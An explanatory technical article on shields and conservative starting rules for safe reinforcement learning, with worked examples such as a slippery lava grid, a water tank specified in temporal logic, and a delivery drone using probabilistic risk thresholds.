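# Encoding safety constraints in advance into learned controllers: shields and conservative starting rules

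## What a shield and a conservative starting rule are

A learned controller chooses its actions using a policy, a rule learned from data or trial and error that maps what the controller observes to an action. The policy is often a neural network. Engineers have built such controllers for drones, spacecraft, building cooling and cars, usually because a good rule would be too complicated to write by hand. Learning a policy this way does not guarantee that it will avoid dangerous actions during or after training.

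Engineers can build safety constraints into a learned controller in advance. One way is to add a shield, a component outside the policy that blocks or replaces actions judged unsafe under a model of the environment. Another is to set a conservative starting rule, a cautious default or tight limit that applies when operation begins and that operators plan to relax as evidence accumulates.

### Learning by trial and error

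In reinforcement learning, the usual method of learning by trial and error, a controller observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The aim is a policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the rewards.

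*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses a small MDP called the slippery cliff, in which the controller crosses a grid with lava on some tiles to reach a goal. The states are positions on the grid and the actions are moves. On a slippery tile, the controller slides with probability 0.1, either north or south depending on the tile's tilt. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into the lava.

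A controller that starts without knowledge of the grid can learn about it only by trying actions and seeing what they do, which is called exploration. A common way to explore is crude. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) had their controller act at random with probability 0.05 and otherwise take the best action it had found so far. Until the controller first slides into the lava, nothing in its data separates lava from floor, so without outside help it can only guess. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes this as the basic obstacle of the field and asks how a system could learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them.

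More training does not necessarily fix the problem. Pranger and Könighofer's unshielded controller settled at a reasonable reward on the slippery cliff but kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

### Three ways to make the learning safer

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) divides methods for safer reinforcement learning into three groups. An engineer can change the reward, add a second function that measures harm, or block unsafe actions as they come up.

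Changing the reward mostly means penalising accidents, but a controller may still risk an accident if doing so gives a higher expected return. Suppose the lava grid has only two routes. The short one ends on a slippery tile beside the lava, where the controller reaches the goal nine times in ten and otherwise slides into the lava. The long one is safe but takes three more steps. With a reward of 1 for the goal, a penalty of 1 for the lava and $\gamma = 0.9$, and discounting from the moment the short route would end, the short route has an expected return of $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.8$ and the long one $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. A controller that maximises return therefore takes the short route. Doubling the penalty lowers the short route's return to 0.7 and reverses the choice, but the designer has to find a large enough penalty, and the controller still has to slide into the lava a few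 times before its estimates reflect it.

Experiments support this. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated car to drive around a block, with a penalty and a restart after every crash. Without a shield, the car was still crashing when the simulation ended. In a grid world from the same paper, an unshielded controller trained with large penalties also earned less reward than the other versions. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) give a likely reason in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*. Heavy penalties early in training can trap a controller in a mediocre policy because it stops exploring near the places where it was penalized.

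A separate cost function removes safety from the reward. The controller then looks for the highest return among policies whose expected cost stays under a limit, so extra reward cannot justify exceeding it. In its basic form, this method still has to incur costs to learn them, and a limit on the average cost allows individual accidents. This is a problem if even one accident during training is unacceptable. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) distinguishes safe reinforcement learning in general, which requires a safe final policy, from safe exploration, which also requires every policy during training to be safe.

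Blocking is the only one of these methods that checks an action after it is chosen and before it is carried out, so only blocking acts before the harm. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) draws the same contrast with reward-based methods, noting that extra rewards make mistakes rarer without preventing them, whereas a designer can define the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour in advance. This requires the designer to know where the boundary is.

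### Shields

A shield starts from a safety specification, which states what must never happen precisely enough for a machine to check. An example is "the controller never enters the lava." A requirement like "the controller eventually reaches the goal" doesn't qualify, because no finite record of the controller's movements could prove it false. The shield also needs a model of the environment, but only of the parts relevant to safety, so the model can omit the goal's position.

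The shield needs a model because checking only the next step can reveal a danger too late to avoid it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before the edge. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 40 metres to stop, so at 30 metres from the edge it has not yet broken a rule but can no longer avoid going over. If the road may be icy and halve the braking, the car could need 80 metres, so at 60 metres it might not stop in time, even though it would on most days. A state is called dangerous when no violation has happened yet but one can no longer be ruled out. The state includes speed, so the same spot on the road can be safe at 10 metres per second. A shield with an absolute guarantee permits only actions that keep the system out of dangerous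 states whatever the environment does.

Engineers can install a shield on either side of the policy. Pranger and Könighofer define both versions through a risk function. Let $\text{risk}(s,a)$ be the probability of an eventual violation after action $a$ in state $s$, provided that every later action is the safest one available, and let $\delta$ be the highest risk the engineer will accept. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions,

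$$\sigma_{pre}(s) = \{a : \text{risk}(s,a) \le \delta\},$$

and the policy picks from the list. A post-shield lets the policy pick first. It passes the action on if the risk is at most $\delta$ and otherwise substitutes another. On the slippery cliff, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 amounted to a minimum distance from the lava, and the shielded controllers reached a high reward early in training with only a few violations.

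Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show how to convert pre-shields into post-shields and vice versa, so the choice between them is mainly practical. A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns, but it complicates training because when the shield replaces an action, the controller receives the reward for an action it did not choose. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting that reward to the shield's action, which the system actually carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider penalizing the rejected action. With either method, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

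For continuous commands, such as a steering angle or a thrust, the usual device is a safety filter, which changes the command only as much as the constraint requires. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared safety filters with masking (the pre-shield's method) and replacement (the post-shield's) on a set of benchmarks. Replacement performed best, though the survey leaves the reason as an open question.

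Every arrangement needs a fallback, which is what the system does when the shield rejects an action or when no safe action is known. The fallback may be a fixed action such as braking, landing or doing nothing, the least risky action available, or a complete second controller that takes over.

All of this holds only inside the model. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot make a camera recognise the obstacle. If the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield will let the system enter it.

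### Conservative starting rules

Often no model is good enough to predict harm, but there is a record of behaviour that caused none. For example, a cooling plant may have run for years between two temperatures, or a robot may have a hand-tuned setting that has never tipped it over. A conservative starting rule limits the controller to what that record covers. *Learning When Not to Learn* lists assumptions that researchers use to get around the problem of learning about catastrophes safely, including full knowledge of the constraint and a fallback action known to be safe. A shield needs full knowledge of the constraint, while a starting rule needs only a known safe action or a baseline that performance must never fall below.

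In the lava grid, an engineer building a shield uses the 0.1 chance of sliding to work out which tiles lie too close to the edge. A starting rule can be written without that figure. It confines the controller to a row of tiles that earlier runs crossed without accident, and opens the next row after enough accident-free crossings. Deciding how many crossings are enough is difficult, and a model would have helped. A shield fails where its model is wrong, while a starting rule fails when conditions drift away from those of the earlier runs or when someone relaxes it on too little evidence.

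Some designs are both a shield and a conservative starting rule. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the engineer knows which moves between states are possible but not how likely they are. They estimate each probability from counts, with a margin of error, and by default build the shield on the worst case within that margin. If an action's estimated probability of leading to an unsafe state ranges from 10 to 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, the shield blocks the action. Before any data exist, the margins are at their widest and nearly every action looks unsafe, so the first shield mostly confines the controller to whatever seems least risky. The program recomputes the shield from the data after every 1,000 episodes.

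### Permissiveness and what a tight constraint costs

Engineers want a constraint that keeps a system safe without forbidding more than it must. Permissiveness is how much of the safe behaviour a constraint leaves to the policy, and its opposite is restrictiveness. A maximally permissive shield never interferes with a policy that already meets the specification. Shields with absolute guarantees can be maximally permissive, but Heck and colleagues prove that once the specification tolerates some probability of harm, no shield can be both maximally permissive and guaranteed safe.

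A tight constraint reduces performance, and the effect is unusually clear in one of the tasks in Brorholt and colleagues' paper. The controller earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well. At each step it has some chance of being dragged in, and later checkpoints are riskier. The table gives the average results for the finished policies over 100 repetitions. The lookahead is the number of future steps over which the shield adds up the risk, so a longer lookahead makes the shield stricter.

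| Shield | Lookahead (steps) | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Learned from data | 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Learned from data | 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| Learned from data | 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Learned from data | 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |
| Built on the true probabilities | 100 | 19.86 | 4.5% |

Much of the unshielded reward could not have been obtained safely, so the whole drop from 30.35 should not be attributed to the shield. To judge the shield's effect, I would compare the two rows with a lookahead of 100.

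They are about equally safe, but the shield built on the true probabilities allows more than twice the reward. The 11.6-point difference comes from not knowing the environment.

A strict shield blocks untried actions as well as those known to be risky, so the controller never gathers the data that could show an untried action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues saw this happen and let random exploratory actions bypass the shield, giving up some safety during training to get the data. Caution also did not reliably make the controller safer. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the worst-case shield kept the controller on an imperfect route it had found early, because the alternatives were less explored and therefore looked worse.

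Other experiments show no such losses. In every scenario that Alshiekh and colleagues tried, the shielded controllers did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and they often learned faster because they spent no time on crashes. These results are compatible with the earlier losses because the effect of safety constraints depends on the task. A shield mostly removes bad options when the best policy is also safe, but safety constraints must reduce performance when the best policy is risky, as it is near the gravity well.

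### Where shields come from

The idea is older than its use in machine learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, described a supervisor that monitors a process, such as a manufacturing line, and keeps it within a specification. The supervisor can only disable events, and it should leave the process as much freedom as the specification allows. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) introduced the word "shield" in *Shield Synthesis*, where they wanted to protect hardware designs too complex to verify in full. Their example is a traffic light controller, which can be as complex as its designers want as long as it never gives both roads green at once. Earlier enforcement methods could halt a program or delay its actions until they proved harmless, but a traffic light has to show something at every moment, so the shield corrects the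 output immediately and changes it as little as possible. Two years later, Alshiekh and colleagues put a shield around a policy that was still learning. They conceded that the method needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when, and argued that this is unavoidable wherever an action's safety depends on the state of the environment.

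## A water tank: computing a shield from written safety rules

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their method using a hot water storage tank, an example small enough to check by hand. The tank holds 100 litres, and water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the inlet valve is open, and not at all when it is closed. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the engineer doesn't know. Every second, the learned controller decides whether the valve should be open or closed, and it must learn which decisions save energy.

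The engineer knows that the tank must never overflow or run dry, and that the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, because frequent switching wears it out. A program uses these rules and the flow rates to compute the shield before the controller takes its first action.

### The rules in temporal logic

Alshiekh and colleagues write the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time:

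$$\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; G(\text{level} < 100) \\
\wedge\; & G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big) \\
\wedge\; & G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}$$

$G$ means "at every moment from now on" and $X$ means "one step later", which is one second for the tank. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right".

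The first clause requires the level to stay above 0 litres, and the second requires it to stay below 100. The third requires the valve to stay closed for at least three seconds once it closes. If it is open now and closed one second from now, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now. The fourth clause is the same with "open" and "closed" exchanged.

An engineer could replace the first two clauses with a list of forbidden water levels. The valve clauses must be written in a language that can describe sequences, because the tank's current state shows whether the valve is open but not when it opened.

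### From the formula to a list of allowed actions

The program first translates the formula into a specification automaton, a finite set of conditions with rules for moving between them as time passes. The automaton keeps track of relevant past events, which a snapshot of the tank doesn't show. For the tank, it has to distinguish six conditions of the valve. The valve is either open or closed, and in each case it must keep its setting for two more seconds, must keep it for one more second, or is free to switch. The automaton only has to distinguish three ranges of water level, measured in whole litres: below 1, from 1 to 99, and above 99. The level has to stay in the middle range.

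The engineer also supplies an abstraction of the environment, a second automaton that describes how the level can change in one second. With the valve closed, the level stays the same or falls by up to 1 litre. With the valve open, it stays the same or rises by up to 2 litres, since at least 1 litre enters and at most 1 leaves. The abstraction contains no probabilities and nothing about the heater. It must include everything the real tank can do, but it may also include behaviour the real tank never shows. Pranger and Könighofer describe how an engineer who starts from a probabilistic model can get a worst-case guarantee by replacing the probabilities with an adversary's choices.

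The program then combines the two automata into a safety game between the controller and the environment. In each round, the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks the next valve setting. The controller wins if the game never reaches a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all violations into one state and all tank behavior that the abstraction excludes into another. The resulting game has 602 states, which would fit six valve conditions times 100 water levels, plus the two merged states.

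Solving the game means finding every state from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, the program works backwards, first marking the violations as dangerous. It then marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until no more states qualify. The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the game. The unmarked states are called the winning region, and in each of them the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system in the region.

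### The thresholds, worked out by hand

Suppose the valve is open and must stay open for one more second. A level of 98 litres is then dangerous, because 2 litres could enter while none leaves, bringing the level to 100. If the valve must stay open for two more seconds, 96 litres is already dangerous, because the level could be 98 a second later. Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to that state, so the shield removes "open" from the list. From 93 litres, the level can reach at most 95, 97 and 99 over the next three seconds, after which the valve can close. The highest level at which the valve may open is therefore 93 litres.

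When the tank is nearly empty, closing the valve risks running it dry. With the valve closed, the level falls by at most 1 litre per second, so closing it at 4 litres leaves at least 1 litre after three seconds. Reopening the valve then stops the fall, because an open valve brings in at least as much water as can leave. Closing the valve at 3 litres could leave the tank empty after three seconds.

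The same reasoning gives the full list for a valve that is free to switch. A valve that switched less than three seconds ago can only keep its setting.

| Valve now | Must keep its setting | May do either | Must switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1–3 litres | 4–97 litres | 98–99 litres |
| Closed | 94–99 litres | 2–93 litres | 1 litre |

At 95 litres, the controller may keep an open valve open for another second, but it must not open a closed one, because it would then have to keep the valve open for three seconds. A rule based on the water level alone could not distinguish these two cases.

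Opening the valve at 94 litres would cause an overflow only if water entered at the full rate and none left for three seconds in a row. That may almost never happen, but the game can't represent how likely an event is. The case of a delivery drone in wind shows how shields that tolerate a small risk can take likelihood into account.

### What the proofs cover

Alshiekh and colleagues prove three properties of their shields, each under its own assumptions. The first, correctness, means that the shielded system never breaks the specification and that the shield always has at least one action to allow. This holds because every state in the winning region the program found has an action that leads to another state in the region. The proof assumes that the abstraction covers everything the environment can do and that the system starts in the winning region. If an engineer switched the shield on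 just after the valve had closed at 2 litres, no sequence of permitted actions could rule out an empty tank.

Under another property, minimum interference, the shield blocks an action only if some environment exists in which that action creates a chance of a violation that no later action can remove. The environment must fit the abstraction and everything observed so far, but it may differ from the real tank. If the real outflow never exceeds half a litre per second, closing at 3 litres is harmless, but the shield still blocks it because the abstraction allows an outflow of 1 litre per second. Interference is therefore minimal only for a given abstraction, and a looser abstraction leads to more blocked actions.

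The last property is that a learning algorithm guaranteed to converge to a best policy in an ordinary MDP still converges behind a shield, to the best policy available under that shield. This holds because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. The proof requires the controller to observe the shield's state as well as the tank's. Otherwise, at 95 litres the choice "open" would sometimes work and sometimes fail for reasons the controller could not see. The shield must also choose its replacement actions by a rule that doesn't change over time. Adding a shield doesn't give a convergence guarantee to an algorithm that lacks one.

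### Rewarding an action that never happened

Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the valve is closed. The controller chooses "open", but a post-shield keeps the valve closed. The controller credits the resulting reward to "close", but it also needs a rule for what to record for "open".

If the controller records a penalty, it can learn to avoid opening the valve at 95 litres without spilling any water, though nothing guarantees that it will. The other option Alshiekh and colleagues discuss is to give "open" the same reward as "close". The controller then has no reason to prefer one to the other, because behind the shield both leave the valve closed. It never has to learn which actions are unsafe, and its best policy may well include some of them. With either option, the controller still needs the shield after training. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) found in *Online Shielding for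 Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained behind a shield mostly behaved less safely without it than policies that had never had one. The same problem arises in the spacecraft docking case.

The controller can also submit a ranked list of actions instead of a single one. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action and picks one itself only if every action on the list is unsafe. This restricts the controller less and lets it update its estimates for several actions in a single step.

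When the shield has to choose an action, the original construction picks an arbitrary safe one. A valve with two settings leaves only one alternative, but a robot may have a dozen safe moves, some of which take it away from its goal. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) criticise existing shields for commonly using a random safe action or a fixed fallback, which ignores how the choice affects later performance. Their shield simulates safe futures from the current state and uses them to adjust the controller's estimates of its actions. In grid worlds, even a short simulation could be enough to find the best path.

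### Four sets of experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. They used a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Task | Rules enforced by the shield | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | No crashes; at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | No violations, faster learning |
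| 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | No violations, optimal path in one version |
| Car | No crashes into walls | 2 s | No crashes, faster learning |
| Seaquest | When to surface and when not to | Not reported | No violations, no gain in score |
| Water tank | Water level and valve timing | Under 1 s | Optimal policy found sooner |

In both grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. In the larger one, the only version of the controller that found the optimal path ranked three actions at a time and received no penalties for the ones the shield rejected. Versions that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on worse routes. This is some evidence against penalising rejected actions, though it comes from one small grid.

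The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. That was enough because the car could turn 90 degrees in twelve steps, while travelling 36 pixels.

In Seaquest, the controller steers a submarine that collects divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced that rule and also kept the submarine from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The shielded controller obeyed both rules but scored no better than the unshielded one. That may be because most of the game consists of avoiding or destroying other objects, which neither rule covers.

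The researchers made the tank's energy use depend on the water level in such a way that a controller could get stuck at a level that was only locally optimal. Two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, both found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but needed significantly less time with it.

### When the model or the sensor is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on the abstraction and on what the shield observes, so a faulty sensor can let the tank fill even when the shield works exactly as proved. Suppose the level sensor reads 3 litres too low. At a true level of 96 litres it shows 93, so the shield allows the valve to open, and the tank could be full two seconds later.

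The engineer can allow for such errors in the model. If the sensor can be off by up to 3 litres in either direction, the valve may open only at readings of 90 or less and close only at readings of 7 or more. This makes the shield less permissive, and it helps only if the error stays within 3 litres.

Some uncertainties are too large for this approach. If a leak could raise the outflow to 2 litres per second, the level could fall even with the valve open, because only 1 litre per second is sure to enter. Every state would then be dangerous, and the program would find no shield. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends weakening the safety requirements in such cases, if possible.

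The game's winning condition makes an unexpected leak worse. Alshiekh and colleagues ask the shield to work only in environments that fit the abstraction, so they count any play in which the environment departs from it as a win for the controller. As a result, once the shield has observed such a departure, the construction as written allows every action from then on. An engineer could instead use that observation, which proves the abstraction wrong, to trigger an alarm and a fallback.

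Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model is unavoidable, which is hard to dispute because a system with no information about which actions are dangerous can't block them in advance. They add that their experiments show building a model is worth the effort, but the experiments are weaker support. The researchers used an exact model for the grid worlds. In Seaquest, the controller received only the screen image, while the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. The experiments therefore show what a shield can do with good information, but not how much safety remains when the information is poor.

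### Large state spaces

The tank's game is tiny, but such games grow quickly. Three tanks that share a water supply would need a single game with about $600^3$, or 216 million, states. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

Könighofer and colleagues use online shielding, which runs alongside the system and analyses only the states it could reach in the near future, rather than computing the whole game. This works when there is time between decisions. For example, a service robot in a corridor doesn't have to choose its next turn until it reaches the end, so a computer can check the options while the robot is moving.

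They tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake in which snakes can turn only at crossings. When the controller's snake enters a corridor, the program works out where the other snake could be by the time the first one reaches the next crossing. For each possible turn there, it calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps. It blocks turns that are too risky but always leaves the safest one available. If the other snake chooses a direction in the meantime, the program can repeat the calculation with less uncertainty.

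The researchers timed 200 such calculations for each lookahead. The slowest took less than a second for lookaheads of up to 17 steps and about three seconds for 20, after which the time grew exponentially. They compared this with an earlier shield for a similar game, which looked 10 steps ahead and took about six hours to compute in advance. The comparison is rough, since the other game had a different map and more opponents. In 100 games, the shielded controller won 96 and the unshielded one won 54.

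This faster method gives a weaker guarantee because the shield checks only a limited number of steps ahead. In the tank example, a shield that looked only two seconds ahead would allow the valve to open at 94 litres, since the level could reach no more than 98 in that time. In the third second, the controller would have to risk an overflow or break the valve rule. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a lookahead longer than the number of steps between neighbouring decisions. They also can't guarantee that the calculation will finish in time, so the system must be able to wait, as a robot can at the end of a corridor but a car on a motorway can't.

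### Rules and models that change during operation

The tank's rules stay the same, but a robot exploring an unknown building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one adds a rule. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues developed a shield for this situation in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025). Their robot sees a square area around itself, which they divide into a grid. At its coarsest, the grid has 20 by 20 cells, each of which may or may not contain an obstacle, so preparing a shield for every arrangement would mean solving $2^{400}$ games.

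Instead, the program computes one shield per cell in advance, each with the single rule that the robot must avoid that cell. When the robot sees obstacles, the program takes the shields for the occupied cells and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. It then removes actions that lead to dead ends. For example, a robot that can't stop or turn back might be approaching a fork with an obstacle in each branch. The shield for the left obstacle allows the approach because the robot could go right, and the shield for the right obstacle allows it because the robot could go left. With both branches blocked, the robot would have no safe action at the fork, so the combined shield must keep it from approaching. Corsi and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the same result as computing a new shield from scratch, as long as the shields for the single cells are maximally permissive.

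An obstacle just outside the visible area could appear too late to avoid, so the researchers treat everything beyond the edge of the area as forbidden. The shield then only allows movements after which the robot can stay inside the area indefinitely. As the robot moves, the program tries to compute a shield for the new view. If the robot's position is not safe under the new shield, the program keeps using the old one until a later shield works. The proof assumes that obstacles don't move.

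Corsi and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 70 random navigation tasks at each of three grid sizes. The robot never collided with anything, but it sometimes got stuck. Preparation took about 3 to 19 minutes, and updating the shield was up to five times faster than recomputing it. Updates took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds on average, while the simulated robot chose a new action every 0.1 seconds. With the slower updates, a physical robot would have to move more slowly or wait for its shield.

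In other cases the rules stay fixed and the engineer's knowledge of the environment improves. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, designed shields that become more permissive as measurements come in. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. At position $x$ and speed $v$, the train may accelerate at rate $A$ for the next $T$ seconds only if

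$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e,$$

where $B$ is its braking rate. The first three terms give the train's position after accelerating, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. An engineer proves once, with the help of a proof assistant, that this condition keeps the train safe. The formula works for every position and speed, so there is no table of states to compute.

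The brakes may not deliver exactly the commanded rate. Feng and colleagues assume that the actual acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. The shield uses the weakest braking that the current bounds on these constants allow. Suppose the train is travelling at 30 metres per second and commands braking at 1 metre per second squared. If $\theta$ is known only to be at least 0.8 and $\varphi$ at most 0.2, the guaranteed braking is only 0.6 metres per second squared, and the shield must allow 750 metres for stopping. If measurements later show that $\theta$ is at least 0.95 and $\varphi$ at most 0.05, the guaranteed braking rises to 0.9 and the distance falls to 500 metres.

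This also makes the shield a conservative starting rule, with a proof that limits how far new measurements may relax it. Tightening the bounds can never turn a state that counted as safe into an unsafe one. But the bounds come from noisy measurements, so the guarantee is now probabilistic and depends on whether the engineer described the noise correctly.

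## A delivery drone in wind: shields that accept some risk

The water tank's shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, even if the violation is unlikely. For a delivery drone flying between buildings, this standard would rule out many useful routes, because a gust might push the drone into a wall from any neighbouring cell. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same problem with sensors and actuators, which rarely fail. A model without failures is too optimistic, but a model in which they always fail leaves the controller nothing useful to do. A probabilistic shield instead calculates how likely each action is to end in harm and blocks those whose risk exceeds a chosen limit.

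### Routes at three risk thresholds

The article demonstrates this with a simulated drone that must carry a package across a grid without hitting a building. Each cell has its own wind direction, and on every move there is a 5 per cent chance that the wind pushes the drone in that direction. The controller receives a reward for delivering the package, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. The researchers trained it without a shield and with each of three pre-shields, which looked 20 steps ahead and had risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

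The unshielded controller learned the shortest and narrowest route, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With a threshold of 0, it flew around the buildings instead.

Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training, but both shields that allowed some risk produced faster learning and a higher reward than the zero-risk shield or no shield.

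The zero-risk shield lowered reward because it forced a detour that training could not shorten. The unshielded controller could fly any route the others flew, so its lower reward must come from the training itself. It had more routes to search, including many that ended in a wall, and it settled on a poor one. The experiment used one map, so it shows that a small risk allowance can help but gives little evidence about whether 0.03 or 0.05 would suit another city.

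An operator can also tighten the threshold when the controller starts to explore near danger and, as with a conservative starting rule, relax it as the controller improves.

### Computing the risk of a move

Let $x_{s,h}$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state from state $s$ within $h$ steps. It is 1 if $s$ is already bad, and 0 if $s$ is not bad and no steps remain. In all other cases,

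$$x_{s,h} = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{s',h-1},$$

where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The sum for a single action is that action's risk, which the shield compares with its threshold.

The article applies the recursion to a corner of a map with numbered columns running east and lettered rows running north. A building occupies cells 5A and 5B, and the wind blows from the southwest. A drone flying north from 4A reaches 4B with probability 0.95, but the wind pushes it into 5B with probability 0.05. If it flies east, it hits the building either way. The equation for 4A is therefore

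$$x_{4A,h} = \min\{\,0.95\,x_{5A,h-1} + 0.05\,x_{5B,h-1},\;\; 0.95\,x_{4B,h-1} + 0.05\,x_{5B,h-1}\,\},$$

with east first and north second.

To calculate the risk for a few cells, suppose the building also fills 5C, everything north of row C is free, and the drone can fly only north or east. From 4C it can leave without risk. From 4B it has to pass 5C, which carries a risk of 0.05. From 4A it has to pass two building cells, so the risk is $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.0975$.

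| Cell | Risk of flying east | Risk of flying north |
|---|---|---|
| 4A | 1 | 0.0975 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3A | 0.0951 | 0.0025 |
| 3B | 0.0475 | 0 |

Flying north from 3A is nearly safe because the drone hits the building only if two gusts come in a row. A threshold of 0 blocks this move, while 0.03 allows it. A threshold of 0.05 also allows the drone to fly east from 3B and north from 4B. In 4A, the risk of every move exceeds all three thresholds, so the shield needs a fallback.

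As with the tank, a short lookahead misses danger. Flying east from 3A appears to carry no risk with a one-step lookahead, and the full risk of 0.0951 shows up only with three steps. But an unlimited lookahead can make the shield useless, because even a small unavoidable risk at every step adds up towards certainty. At 0.1 per cent per step, the total is about 2 per cent over 20 steps and 63 per cent over 1,000. The article suggests setting the lookahead to the length of the mission, the battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps.

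If a task has no natural end, a program can repeat the recursion until the values settle. These values approach the true risk from below, so stopping early makes actions look safer than they are. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses a method that computes an upper bound on the risk.

Pranger and Könighofer automated most of this work. Their MiniGridSafe adds random slips and moving opponents to MiniGrid, a popular library of grid worlds, and generates the probabilistic model of each world. The engineer specifies the harm, such as reaching an unsafe tile within 15 steps, and sets a threshold. Outside these grid worlds, the engineer must still write the model and a function that translates the controller's observations into the model's states.

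The shielded controller committed only a few violations on the slippery cliff, which shows how well this approach works when the model is right. The model should match the simulated world because the program derives both from the same description. A drone operator can't be as sure that a model of the wind is accurate.

### Why a limit on each step does not limit the flight

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a thought experiment to show a weakness of such thresholds. At each of four steps, a controller can take action A or a riskier action B, and the probability of harm over all four steps must not exceed 0.1. Any policy that takes B at most once meets this limit. The question is whether the shield should allow B at the second step.

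A shield that uses the recursion will allow it, because the controller could take A from then on and stay within the limit. By the same reasoning, it will allow B at the third and fourth steps. If B carries a risk of 0.1 each time, a controller that always takes it comes to harm with probability

$$1 - 0.9^4 = 0.3439,$$

or about 34 per cent. Each check assumes that the remaining steps will be as safe as possible, and the controller never has to make that assumption true.

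The drone's thresholds have the same limitation, so a threshold of 0.05 does not mean that at most one flight in 20 will crash. A flight with a fresh 5 per cent risk at each of 20 steps would crash with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. The actual figure may be much lower, because real routes pass near walls in only some cells.

The shield could instead allow B at the second step only if the controller had not taken it at the first. The article describes shields of this kind as conservative and hard to compute, because they block actions on account of earlier risks that did no harm. The article also discusses forbidding B altogether, which works in this example but can leave a controller with no permitted action even where safe policies exist.

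The article uses the recursive version, which makes sense for a drone already in the air. Once the drone has passed the first gap unharmed, that risk is over. But an operator planning 1,000 flights has to count the risk from every gap, and would lose about 344 drones on average instead of the intended 100.

Another design uses a relative threshold. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues compared each action with the safest one available. In the notation of Heck and colleagues, this $\delta$-shield allows an action if

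$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(s,a) \le \min_{a'} \text{risk}(s,a').$$

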